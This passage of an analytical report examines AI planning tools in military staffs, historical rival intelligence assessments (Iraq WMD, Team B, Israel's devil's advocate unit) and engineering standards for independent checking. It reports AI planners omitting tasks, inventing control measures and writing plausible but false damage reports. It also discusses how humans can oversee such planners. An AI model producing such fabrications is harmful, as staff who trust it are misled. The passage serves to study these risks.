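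About 60% of the failures were omissions. Models also made mistakes that the experts had specifically warned about, most often when listing known facts. A typical error there is to record an unconfirmed report as established. A staff can find false statements by checking them against the order, but omissions are harder to find. An officer who starts her rival option from such an analysis could repeat its omissions even if everything she read was true.

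Scale AI, which led the MA-Bench study, sells Donovan, but the models' low scores do little to promote it. The study has no briefs by human staffs, partly because a brief takes a planning team a week or more to write. Human planners may find unstated judgements as hard as the models do, and nobody knows whether they would miss the same ones.

### Human plans on machine-made foundations

Headquarters that want to keep people in charge often let AI prepare the analysis and leave the courses of action to officers. A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division did this in a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana, according to three of its officers, writing for the Modern War Institute. AI tools extracted tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order and drafted the mission analysis. The plans officer then built the courses of action by hand at a map with the commander and the operations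 officer.

The brigade finished three complete orders in about 23 hours each, and its officers regard human authorship of the courses of action as their most important finding. Having humans write them keeps judgement about risk with the people responsible. But if the AI's extraction of tasks missed an implied one, the officers may have left it out of their plan.

The officers checked the AI's output and found wrong unit names, reversed phase lines (the lines on a map that coordinate movement), made-up control measures, and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. All of these errors are visible on the page. The officers listed no omissions, although omissions are the most common error in MA-Bench. The brigade's tools may have left little out, or the officers may not have noticed what was missing.

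The same brigade also used AI to question its plans. Its executive officer had a tool generate questions and took them to a staff meeting. One was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early.

Officers also seem to choose AI help at the stage where it affects framing most. At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, a small number of students had a language-model tool in four of the five planning exercises of 2024–25. In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025) found from surveys and the vendor's usage data that the students used it most during mission analysis. Use fell later, though those who kept using it said they got better answers.

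Students were also keener to use the tool outside their own speciality. An Army artillery officer told Chapa and Cantu that he used it much more readily when an exercise made him a supply or information planner. In the largest exercise, where many students worked in their own fields, they often found its answers redundant. This pattern is sensible, since a novice gains more from general knowledge than an expert does, but it means that officers rely on the tool where they are least able to spot its mistakes.

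That redundancy could be a faint sign of overlapping knowledge, but the evidence for it is students' impressions. Nobody in the trial measured whether AI use made the plans better, worse or more alike. Chapa and Cantu recommend that planning teams compare their work with AI output at set points in every phase. When the staff is developing a rival option, it should write its own problem statement before the first comparison.

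Students often asked one another first and so did not use the AI tool. Chapa and Cantu treat this as an obstacle to adoption. It may also be a modest safeguard against the AI's framing, if the colleagues have not all consulted the same tool.

### AI in doctrine and officer education

AI could also make the two planners' assumptions more alike long before a mission begins. The clearest evidence comes from the Army's doctrine directorate, which writes the manuals. According to Stenson, it is training all its writers in generative AI, appointing an expert in each division and adding the subject to its course for new writers. Most uses so far are modest, such as searching hundreds of texts for historical examples and checking grammar.

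In a few cases, AI supplied some of the content. One officer told Stenson that his team gave a tool some first thoughts, received three paragraphs and used one sentence, which he considered powerful. That is a tiny contribution, and the directorate requires people to review every line a model produces. In another case, AI wrote a question for a doctrine test from an outdated manual, and the person preparing the test caught the error only because of their expertise. If they had missed it, officers would have learned an obsolete rule that a model trained on old manuals might also apply.

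AI has a larger role in some exercises. In the 2025 school year, 61 students at the Command and General Staff College acted as the staff of an infantry division, and AI played the corps headquarters above them. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes how the AI wrote intelligence updates, reports of damage to the enemy and revised versions of the corps commander's intent. The officer running the AI headquarters came from the medical service and had little experience in targeting or intelligence collection.

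The instructors fed the AI's summaries back to it, and by the third day it was forecasting the enemy's order of march and objectives five days ahead. Reports averaged 20 pages, whereas in earlier years they had rarely exceeded three. The article's author warns that models can write plausible but false damage reports and forecasts about the enemy, and a single non-specialist would struggle to check 20 pages for such errors.

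Such an enemy, like NATO's automated opposing force, could give students the same blind spots that an AI planner has. But the article reports no follow-up of the students, and two weeks with a simulated corps may have little effect on a career.

The November 2025 wargame raises a similar concern about how officers learn which plans work. Its AI agent judged each course of action using joint doctrine, books on the enemy and tables of missile effectiveness. The organisers simulated hundreds of outcomes in each turn and suggest that this made nine turns worth about 900 in an ordinary wargame. But every run used the same tables, so repetition could reduce random variation without revealing errors in the tables. Earlier versions of the agent had favoured the American side unacceptably. The organisers nevertheless want AI-enabled wargaming to be the default in all the college's planning exercises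 from the 2026–27 academic year.

Models may have already absorbed much of an officer's schooling. In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) report that faculty gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the oral examination that senior officers take after their core courses. All four passed without receiving the course materials, with overall grades from B to A. The eight examiners knew they were questioning machines, and a good grade does not show that a model would make the same mistakes as a graduate. Some of the models' errors would be surprising from a well-prepared graduate, such as naming the wrong concept as the one that guides joint operations. The result mainly shows that an officer can't assume her formal education gives her knowledge the AI planner lacks.

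### No trial has measured the overlap

These trials compared speed, the number of options, average quality or resemblance. None measured how often officers and an AI planner fail on the same problem, so a coincident-failure ratio cannot be calculated from them. A few other studies come closer to measuring this.

In May 2025 the Army's 41st Field Artillery Brigade compared courses of action from a language model called CamoGPT with those of its own planners. Maxwell, Roger and Davis report in *Finding Blind Spots, Gaining Tempo* that the model exposed gaps in reconnaissance, flaws in the order of fires and supply limits that staffs might miss under pressure. The human planners were better at coordinating with manoeuvre units, planning deception and judging context. The two sides noticed different things, but Maxwell and colleagues do not say how many mistakes both made. Both also relied on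 the staff's estimate of where the enemy was, so an error in that estimate would have misled both.

An older comparison had better controls. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) describes a test of CADET, a program that expands a sketch of a course of action into a detailed schedule. Nine judges graded schedules from CADET and from human staffs for five Army scenarios. The schedules all had the same visual style, and the judges did not know that computers had played any part. The grades showed very little difference in quality. A staff typically needed about 16 person-hours for one schedule. However, the sketch had already settled the main idea of each plan, and the grades did not measure whether the schedules had the same mistakes.

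Solopova and colleagues found that people and models in their crisis games agreed more in cooperative scenarios than in competitive ones, but this finding is about whether they made the same choices, not whether they made the same errors. The missile-programme study looked at a purchase rather than a military operation.

The most promising records come from Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*. They gave six officers and three models the same ten historical battles, with names, dates and places removed to prevent recall of the results. For each battle, they listed about 30 facts about what happened and why. Annotators marked each fact as present or absent in each answer, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. On the first battle, the best model scored 0.881 and one captain scored 0.877, on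 a scale where 1 means an answer contained every fact and no false claims.

The marks behind those accuracy scores could also show how often an officer and a model missed the same fact. The estimate would be rough with only six officers, and recognising why a battle was won is a different task from planning one. Still, it would be a direct measurement on military material and would need no new exercise.

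## Rival assessments in intelligence before AI

Intelligence agencies used rival assessments long before AI could contribute to them. Three well-known cases are the 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons, a panel of outsiders that reassessed the Soviet Union in 1976, and an Israeli unit whose job is to argue against its own colleagues. None gives a coincident-failure ratio, because each concerns only one or two questions. But they involved real opponents who were hiding things, and researchers can use inquiries and released documents to trace which inputs the rival analysts shared.

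### One source behind the germ factories

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate concluding that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of the agencies also judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Post-war searches showed that nearly all of this was wrong. The WMD Commission, appointed by the president, reviewed thousands of pages of documents and interviewed hundreds of officials before reporting on Iraq in its 2005 *Case Study*.

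Earlier estimates had held that Iraq could have biological weapons. The new estimate stated with "high confidence" that it had them. The CIA's public paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), makes the claim without qualification in its key judgements. The change came mainly from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who described mobile factories for making germs. A foreign intelligence service questioned him but would not let the Americans do so. It passed the results to the Pentagon's human-intelligence service, which circulated almost 100 of his reports among the agencies.

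Three other people supplied one report each. The CIA's operations directorate and a foreign intelligence service had already judged one of them a fabricator, but his report stayed in use because nobody withdrew it. Another took back his story after the war. The estimate nevertheless cited "multiple sources". This was correlation neglect, and frequent reporting probably made it worse. The WMD Commission found that daily articles for the president could look like mounting confirmation even when they all came from the same source.

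CIA analysts checked Curveball's story by confirming that some of the places he described existed, and American contractors found that his factory design would work. But a liar who knew the buildings and some engineering would have passed the same checks. Images of one site were a better test, and they showed a wall across the path that the mobile factories supposedly used. Analysts discounted this evidence because the rest of the story was plausible, and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

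Nobody took responsibility for checking the source himself. The Pentagon's service saw its role as only passing on his reports and left the question to analysts, who could judge only whether the reports made sense. Foreign support added little, since at least one other foreign service that endorsed the reports was getting them from the same man. In April 2002 that service told the CIA privately that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, but it continued to back him officially.

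The nearest thing to a rival assessment came from the CIA officers who dealt with the service handling Curveball. Their division chief recalled a lunch in autumn 2002 at which the service's representative called Curveball "crazy" and possibly a fabricator. On December 19, one of the chief's subordinates argued at a CIA meeting that nobody had properly vetted Curveball and that the agency shouldn't rely on him. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed and technically accurate, and the analyst prevailed. A memorandum written the next day played down the doubts.

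Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims in his speech to the United Nations in February 2003. He had tried to remove doubtful material from the speech, but nobody told him of the officers' concerns. Senior CIA officials later gave conflicting accounts of who had heard those concerns.

The operations officers knew less about biological weapons than the analyst did, but more about the source, Curveball. The people with the strongest doubts about him did not know how much the case depended on him. The division chief did not press his doubts at first, because he assumed that the case rested on other sources too. The analysts knew how much depended on Curveball, but they trusted him.

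The error also spread to other subjects. One senior analyst told the Commission that the chemical weapons specialists had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme. Curveball's reports reversed this drift, because the specialists reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

The chemical judgement had another weakness. The agencies more than doubled their collection of satellite images of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, but the analysts did not know how much it had grown. They saw more activity in the images and concluded that the Iraqis were doing more, but much of the apparent increase may have come from taking more pictures.

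### Who knew what about the aluminium tubes

In March 2001, American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium alloy tubes. They obtained samples from a seized shipment, so the rival experts could examine the same metal. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to enrich it for use in bombs. The Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear laboratories, thought they were more likely to be the bodies of small rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. After the war, the official search team also concluded they were for rockets.

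The Department of Energy had specialists who understood centrifuges, and tests at its Oak Ridge laboratory showed that the aluminum tubes Iraq was ordering could enrich uranium, but badly. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made with these tubes to produce one bomb a year. It was ordering enough tubes for at least 100,000, far more than any country seeking a bomb had operated. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq's Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented*, experts from three of the department's laboratories reviewed the CIA's analysis and disagreed with it.

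The other side made mistakes that centrifuge specialists were well placed to catch. In August 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency compared the tubes with a well-known centrifuge design by the engineer Gernot Zippe and gave its wall thickness as 2.8 millimetres, close to that of the Iraqi tubes. The Brookings Institution's *Technical Difficulties* explains that Zippe's walls were only about 1 millimetre thick, and that the wrong figure still appeared in the October estimate. The estimate also treated the price of up to $17.50 a tube as suspiciously high, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for tubes with looser specifications.

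Analysts needed little expertise to understand the most important fact, which was that the tubes had the same alloy and dimensions as those in an earlier Iraqi rocket, the Nasser 81. Iraq had declared that rocket to international inspectors in 1996, and the Energy Department had published its measurements within the government in August 2001. Yet the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official authority on conventional weapons, judged the tubes highly unlikely to be for rockets.

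The Army centre's two main rocket analysts later told the Commission that they had not known the dimensions of the Nasser 81, had no access to the inspectors' information and had never received Energy's paper. Their opinion nevertheless made the CIA more confident. One CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket on which the Nasser 81 was modelled, which would have let the agency check that opinion. The agency refused in September 2002, saying it already knew what the tubes were for.

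The agencies settled their position by a vote. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), roughly ten agencies had one vote each, and the CIA won the support of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and several military agencies. The National Security Agency, which intercepts messages, therefore had as much say as the Department of Energy, which was responsible for American centrifuge development. The State Department's vote probably added little technical evidence of its own either, since its intelligence bureau accepted the Department of Energy's assessment of the tubes.

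Of the two dissenters, only the State Department's bureau also dissented on the larger question of whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It judged that the evidence indicated at most a limited effort. The bureau seems to have differed from the majority in its standard of proof. The Commission found that most analysts had come to require evidence that Iraq did *not* have forbidden weapons, and treated missing evidence as a sign of successful hiding. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story.

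The Department of Energy agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It rejected the tubes as evidence but relied on weaker signs, including reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. Those reports came from forged documents, one of which dated a meeting "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", although that day was a Friday. An Energy analyst later conceded to the Commission that before the war the department had not wanted to deny that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. The department's specialists had challenged one piece of evidence, but the department kept the assumption that had made it look convincing.

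That assumption was reasonable in origin, because after the 1991 Gulf War the agencies discovered that they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme, and analysts were determined not to repeat the mistake. A shared lesson can therefore lead separate agencies to similar judgements, much as a shared data feed does.

*What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) reports that a one-page summary for the president included both departments' dissenting views on the tubes. Yet officials played down the dissents when they cited the tubes in public, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

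It's harder to establish whether politics influenced the estimate itself. The Commission found no evidence of political pressure. The Carnegie Endowment suspects that policymakers' views began to influence the agencies unduly in 2002, because the agencies' assessments changed so sharply that year. Haste may also have affected the estimate. Analysts from four agencies told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the drafting had been unusually rapid, which probably made it harder to resolve a technical dispute.

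### Team B and the Soviet Union

Team B was a deliberate attempt to produce a rival view. In April 1976 the president's outside advisory board on intelligence proposed an experiment in "competitive analysis" because it had found weaknesses in the yearly estimate of Soviet strategic forces. George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, approved it. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Team B* explains that teams of outside experts would assess the same highly classified data as the government's analysts.

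The best-known panel, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard specialist on the Soviet Union, assessed Soviet objectives. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that the group at the August 18 meeting included General Daniel Graham and Paul Wolfowitz, and that Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, who later joined. The panel's report, finished in December, took a more alarming view of Soviet aims than the official estimate did.

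Since both sides had the same data, the difference must have come largely from how they read it. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the report with a sympathetic introduction, criticises the analysts for viewing each Soviet weapons programme in isolation. Programmes that look like separate precautions when studied one by one can look like preparation for war when studied together. Team B also argued that the Soviet military did not face the financial limits of a Western one, and so expected more from the same economy.

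Different assumptions alone can lead two readers of the same report to very different conclusions. Suppose a CIA analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that Moscow is seeking the ability to win a nuclear war, and an outsider thinks there is a 60% chance. Both then read a report that is three times as likely to appear if Moscow is seeking that ability as if it is not. By the rules of probability, the analyst should move to 43% and the outsider to 82%. If the ratio were thirty instead of three, they should move to 88% and 98%.

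A president can learn from their disagreement after the weaker report that the evidence can't settle the question and that the answer depends heavily on what the reader believed beforehand, though the disagreement adds no information about Moscow. This is especially useful if the official estimate presents its assumptions as findings. But the president would learn more from several panels with different starting points, because a single panel shows only how far the answer moves in one direction.

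The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* accepted outside review as legitimate and considered some of Team B's criticisms valid, especially on technical intelligence. The main fault it found was that the organisers had set up the exercise so that the panel on objectives represented only one segment of opinion. The WMD Commission later cited Team B as a warning that contrarian groups should not merely take a harder line than the official view.

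The committee expressly declined to judge which estimate was correct, and later verdicts conflict. Powerbase's *Team B* quotes Raymond Garthoff, who thought it unsurprising that a panel with ominous assumptions came up with "more ominous findings". An encyclopedia article, also titled *Team B*, quotes a defender who accepts that the panel made mistakes of its own but says Russian sources have since shown it to be "fundamentally correct on all the key issues".

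Both verdicts could be partly right, because they may concern different claims. A panel might read Soviet military doctrine correctly and still exaggerate what Soviet factories could build. A fair test would compare the two estimates claim by claim with what Soviet records now reveal, and neither verdict is based on such a comparison. The case therefore shows that different people and assumptions can produce a different answer from the same data, but not that the new answer was better.

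### Israel's devil's advocates

Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, Israel's leaders relied almost entirely on the assessment of Military Intelligence. Zamir describes how they excluded the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, from the main discussions when it held a different view. After the war, Military Intelligence created a small unit to challenge its own assessments. Israelis know it as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase for the opposite view.

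INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, Kobi Michael's review of a 2023 book by insiders, describes how the unit works. The unit belongs to the organisation it criticises and reviews the research division's work, so it has most of its information in common with the division. It is also far smaller and can't read everything the division reads. The insiders expect this gap to widen as the volume of data grows and the intelligence services place more trust in "quantification and automation".

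The unit has trouble finding a clear claim to oppose because analysts often write their arguments vaguely or mix several together. If it criticizes too harshly, it damages its relations with the analysts and may lose its place in their discussions. The study found that the unit's influence depends closely on how much the head of Military Intelligence trusts the unit's head. Attempts to create a similar body for all of Israel's intelligence services failed.

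In September 2023 the head of the Israeli military's Devil's Advocate Unit warned four times that Hamas, the group that ruled Gaza, might soon start a confrontation. He circulated papers to senior military and political decision-makers on September 21 and 26, and spoke at an annual assessment meeting on September 26 and at a debate before the head of Military Intelligence on September 27. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* takes these dates from a letter he wrote after the October 7 attack.

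He argued that Hamas would act because two political trends threatened its position. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was showing signs of recovery. His case depended on rejecting the official assumption that Hamas wanted quiet. It did not require secret information, since anyone who followed the region knew of the Saudi talks.

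The letter does not record how his readers replied, but the official assessment evidently did not change. In a call shortly before the attack, the head of Israel's Southern Command reported that everyone he had consulted in Military Intelligence and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, put the likelihood of an attack in the coming hours at almost zero (Israel Hayom, 2026).

Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) reports that Southern Command and the Gaza Division had built a single model of warning signs with Military Intelligence and the Shin Bet. The most important sign in it was the behaviour of the Nukhba, Hamas's elite force. When Hamas activated SIM cards in Gaza that night, an officer checked this against the model, which gave SIM cards less importance than the Nukhba's behaviour.

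Other people had more concrete warnings. In an email quoted by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, wrote in late September or early October that a Hamas plan was no longer only on paper. A senior intelligence officer had answered the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." The sergeant's evidence of how Hamas might attack would have greatly strengthened the review unit head's argument for why it might attack soon, but the unit head's letter, as The Times of Israel reports it, mentions no such evidence.

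Busy officials also have an understandable reason to discount a devil's advocate. Suppose the chance of a major attack in any month is 2%. If a unit's job is to argue every month that war is coming, its latest paper leaves the chance at 2%. If the unit instead issues a special warning before 80% of attacks and in only 10% of quiet months, a warning raises the chance to 14%. A reader who can't tell a routine objection from a special warning may treat both as routine. This resembles the laboratory finding that an assigned role made the same arguments less effective.

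With these figures, even a special warning would be a false alarm 86% of the time. But a 14% chance of a major attack could easily justify keeping more soldiers near the border for a few weeks, so the head of the unit only had to convince his readers that war was likely enough to justify a precaution. However, his warning, as reported, gave neither a date nor a way to estimate one.

The book argues that the unit should be judged by whether it encourages competing interpretations, not by whether its assessments prove correct. This is a fair standard for a unit that must argue the unlikely case. But the book was written by insiders, and by their standard the unit could succeed however often the official view was disastrously wrong. The unit also does badly by that standard in this case, because on the last night the organisations responsible for Gaza seem to have had no competing interpretation.

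### What made a rival view useful

The table compares the rival views by what they shared with the majority and what set them apart.

| Rival view | Shared with the majority | Different | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA operations officers on Curveball | His reports | Knowledge of the man | Sound, but never reached Powell |
| Energy Department on the tubes | The samples | Centrifuge expertise and rocket measurements | Right, but outvoted |
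| Energy Department on the nuclear programme | The belief that Iraq was rebuilding it | Which evidence it relied on | Wrong |
| State Department on the nuclear programme | The other agencies' evidence | Standard of proof | Nearer the truth, but outvoted |
| Team B | Secret data on Soviet forces | People and assumptions | Accuracy still disputed |
| Israel's review unit | Military Intelligence's assessments | Starting assumption | Right about the danger, but the assessment did not change |

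Different information gave analysts the strongest grounds for correcting a mistake. An analyst who learned that the tubes had the same measurements as an older Iraqi rocket had a reason to change her mind, whatever she believed about Saddam Hussein. The doubts about Curveball gave analysts a similar reason. Expertise mattered mainly because it helped people find and interpret such facts. The Army centre was regarded as expert but lacked the relevant measurements, and its opinion did harm because others deferred to it.

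Different assumptions were less reliable. They helped the State Department's bureau and the Israeli unit get closer to the truth, but nobody can say with confidence whether they did the same for Team B. A rival assumption can reopen a question that the majority has closed, but somebody then has to look for evidence. Military Intelligence's reforms since 2023 seem to reflect this. *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield* (Ben Kimon, 2026) describes how they are bringing intelligence closer to the battlefield and expanding its field capabilities.

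Sharing information had opposite effects in the two halves of the Iraq case. The Army's rocket analysts would have done better if Energy's paper had reached them. But the agencies shared Curveball's reports efficiently, so they all made the same mistake. The doubts about him stayed inside the CIA. Wide circulation would have done less damage if every report had included a note on who the source was and how little anyone had checked him.

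The sound rival views also failed at different points, so no single remedy would have worked for all of them. The doubts about Curveball never reached the person who needed them. The dissent on the tubes reached the president, but the majority disagreed with it. The Israeli warnings went to senior decision-makers, who kept their existing view. Stein (2024) argues that explanations of surprise must include political leaders' worldviews and priorities as well as the failings of intelligence agencies. If she is right, even an excellent review unit inside military intelligence can correct only part of the problem.

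The WMD Commission wanted intelligence agencies to have formal contrarian groups with a licence "to be troublesome", but thought them an incomplete solution because they usually test a judgement after others have finished it. It thought analysts should also weigh competing explanations for each piece of evidence as it arrives. In the tubes case, that would have meant looking up the Italian rocket before deciding that the tubes were for centrifuges.

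### Hindsight and the choice of famous failures

All of these judgements benefit from knowing the outcome. The Commission called hindsight an "occupational hazard" and did not blame the agencies for suspecting that Iraq had kept forbidden weapons. The rocket explanation also left some facts unexplained. The search team found that Iraq had used less precise tubes in its rockets before, and that it accepted poorer ones made in Iraq while still trying to buy better ones abroad. A careful analyst in 2002 could reasonably have kept some suspicion that the tubes were meant for centrifuges.

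Warning signs are especially hard to judge afterwards. In *October 7*, Eyal and Ben Kimon (2026) describe five unusual signs from the eve of the attack, including movements by rocket and anti-tank units and the Hamas military chief's entry into an emergency shelter. These signs look alarming now, but to judge how alarming they should have looked then, one would need to know how often similar signs had appeared on nights when nothing happened. The commanders were also weighing reassuring signs, which are easy to forget because they turned out to be misleading.

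Many of the witnesses have reputations to protect. The head of the Israeli review unit described his warnings two months after the attack, and the CIA's officials contradict each other about Curveball. Swan (2026) reports in *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures* that the Israeli army has dismissed the officer for allegedly rejecting detailed warnings. He has filed objections to the army's decision to blame him personally, according to Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (2026).

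The choice of cases also makes dissenters look more reliable than they are. Inquiries investigate disasters, so their reports are full of dissenters who were right. Suppose a review unit argues against 200 official yes-or-no assessments, 190 of which are correct. The unit is right 10 times, but historians who study only the 10 failed assessments will find that it was right every time. The Iraq case offsets this bias slightly, because Energy was right about the tubes but wrong about the nuclear programme in the same estimate.

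Studying famous failures doesn't reliably prevent new ones. Israel spent decades examining the surprise attack of 1973, yet Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, finds that groupthink, contempt for the enemy and overconfidence in technology had returned by 2023. To learn how often rival assessments help, an agency could draw old assessments at random from its archive, including routine ones that proved correct. It could then score both the official view and any dissent against what later became known.

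## What independent information, methods and people would require

Investigators can work out which inputs rival analysts shared, but only after something has gone wrong. Engineers who build reactor controls or spacecraft software have to establish independence before a failure, so they write down what it requires and check for it. Their rules concern computer systems, but a headquarters could adapt many of them.

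### Independence from the developers

A second group of engineers often checks critical software separately from the people who wrote it. Engineers call this independent verification and validation, and IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, defines it in standard 1012. The 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts. The current edition (IEEE, 2025) covers hardware and whole systems as well as software.

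Technical independence means that the checkers had no part in developing the software, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own test tools. If a separate tool would cost too much, they may share the developers' tool, but they must first test it for faults that could hide errors in the software. Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to a separate organisation, choose what to examine, and report to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget, so nobody can stop the checks by spending the money elsewhere.

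A rival team in a headquarters would be technically independent if its officers wrote their own problem statement and had not prepared the AI planner's inputs. The fused sensor feed is a shared tool, so under IEEE's rule somebody should test it, perhaps by hiding friendly vehicles in a wood and checking whether they appear on the map. Managerial independence would let the team brief the commander directly and choose which parts of the machine's plan to challenge. The team's equivalent of a budget is time, patrols and drones, so it is not financially independent if the operations officer can reassign its only patrol. The National Academies, in a review of the Space Shuttle's software, warned that deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to cut independent checks just when they should expand them.

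IEEE describes five common arrangements. The strictest gives a separate organisation all three kinds of independence, and regulations generally require it where an error could cost lives or the whole mission. A river crossing belongs in that category. But a rival cell of officers from the same headquarters is closer to what IEEE calls the internal form, in which the developers' colleagues do the checking. IEEE warns that these colleagues may overlook errors because they share the assumptions that hid those errors from the developers. Their advantage is that they already know the system.

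### Seven kinds of difference in a reactor

A nuclear plant has several copies of the system that shuts the reactor down, so a random breakdown in one copy does no harm. A design mistake is more dangerous because every copy contains it. *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*, a 2010 report by Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, examines how much diversity is enough to protect against such mistakes. It distinguishes seven kinds of diversity and ranks the forms of each by how much they help. The table gives the strongest form of each kind, with a rough counterpart in a headquarters.

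| Kind of diversity | Strongest form in a reactor | Counterpart in a headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital | Planning by hand beside an AI planner |
| Manufacturer | Different makers and different designs | Planning software from another company |
| Processing equipment | Different processor architectures | A different underlying model |
| Function | Different physical mechanisms, such as control rods and boron | Closing the roads with artillery instead of crossing |
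| Life cycle | Different design organisations | A team from another headquarters |
| Logic | Different algorithms and program structure | A different planning procedure |
| Signal | Different quantities, sensed by different physical effects | A ground patrol beside drone video |

The ranking for signals is especially useful to a commander. It places measuring a different quantity by a different physical effect first, and adding more sensors of the same type last. A second drone over the southern bank therefore provides the weakest kind of separate information. A patrol that hears engines or finds tracks is much better, because camouflage that works against a camera does not hide the sound or the tracks.

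The report also recommends three basic combinations. The strongest pairs analogue with digital technology, as the Sizewell plant in Britain does. The others pair different kinds of digital technology or different processors. All three also include different signals, functions and design organisations, so using different technology does not remove the need for different measurements. If a headquarters gives its human planners and its AI planner the same feed, it has design diversity but not signal diversity.

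Companies that applied earlier guidance tended to rely on "human diversity", which meant using different people to design and build the systems, because it left the least uncertainty about what regulators would accept. The 2010 report calls this life-cycle diversity, partly to avoid confusion with a human operator backing up a machine. A headquarters may also be tempted to rely on using different people, since a list of different names is easier to produce than a separate source of intelligence.

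In its report, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases its recommended combinations on expert judgement and existing practice, and acknowledges that nobody can prove mathematically that they guarantee independent failures. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) likewise notes that countries design backup systems to different criteria and have not agreed on how much diversity is adequate.

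One of the report's examples from outside the nuclear industry suggests a kind of rival option that takes less work. Four of the Space Shuttle's computers ran the same flight software, written by IBM. A fifth ran backup software that other companies had written to separate and simpler requirements, without reusing any of IBM's code. The backup's flight-control portion was only about 6,000 words of computer instructions, so engineers could test it exhaustively. In the same way, a rival option could be a short plan for getting part of the division across at another place, simple enough for a small staff to check thoroughly. The Shuttle's two systems used the same type of computer and the same programming language, so a fault in either could have affected both systems.

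### Separate organisations with the same model

Ghanem objects that two organisations can be technically, managerially and financially independent and still license the same AI model, adapt their models from a common base, or train them on the same public data. They would then meet IEEE's definition but share blind spots. The table adapts Ghanem's list of six things that two participants can share, with examples from a headquarters.

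| What they share | Example in a headquarters | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both models learned from the same published campaigns | Ask the makers what data they used, and plant traceable items in public sources |
| Model ancestry | An officer drafts with a chatbot built on the AI planner's base model | Compare failures on test problems |
| Training procedure and maker | One company trained both models to prefer cautious answers | Compare models from different makers, and hide who wrote each plan from the graders |
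| Tools and context | Both planners read the same fused feed | Audit the set-up, and plant traceable items in the feed |
| Method of checking | A model reviews another model's fuel estimate, and nobody calculates it | List the faults that each non-AI check can find |
| Standard of correctness | Both planners work from the same problem statement | Ask higher command to review the statement |

Buying from another company addresses the third row and part of the second, but usually not the first. The fourth row matters most in the river example, since two unrelated models would both read the false map. A staff that uses no chatbot avoids the second and third rows entirely, but it still shares the feed and perhaps the problem statement.

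Ghanem's article contains no experiment, so its claim that company labels are a poor guide to independence is a hypothesis, though the mixed results from pairing models made by different companies are consistent with it. Ghanem doesn't reject IEEE's rules, which were meant for people and remain useful for keeping a human reviewer free of pressure from the builders. But the rules can't show whether two planners will make different mistakes.

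### Information

In the river example, deceived sensors account for 36 of the 38 joint failures in every thousand missions, so separate information is the most valuable thing a headquarters can give its rival team. The best kind is information the team collects itself, for example through its own patrols. This removes the shared data feed, but doctrine, training and the order from above are still shared.

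A patrol may also need a whole night, can lose soldiers, and may alert the enemy to the crossing. It leaves the staff less time to plan. Suppose the staff's plans therefore fail in 15% of ordinary missions instead of 5%, and its patrols fail to report in 10% of missions, none of which are missions where the sensors are deceived. The staff's overall failure rate then rises from 10.5% to 19.5%, but both plans fail in only 18 missions per thousand, less than half as many as with the shared feed. Separate collection would keep reducing joint failures until the staff's failure rate in ordinary missions reached about 35%.

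Access to raw reports requires fewer resources. It avoids errors introduced when software combines or summarises reports, and it can show that several entries on the map come from one source. It does not correct errors in the reports themselves. If camouflage hid a target from the camera, the original video may be as misleading as the map, although an officer might notice something odd in it.

The main requirement is reading time, and how the staff chooses its reports matters a great deal. Suppose the headquarters has a hundred reports about the southern bank, and five of them contradict the map. Officers who read twenty at random have a 68% chance of seeing at least one of the five, but they will see none if the AI planner picks twenty that fit its plan. Random sampling therefore takes little reading time and helps protect the staff against a planner that also controls what they read.

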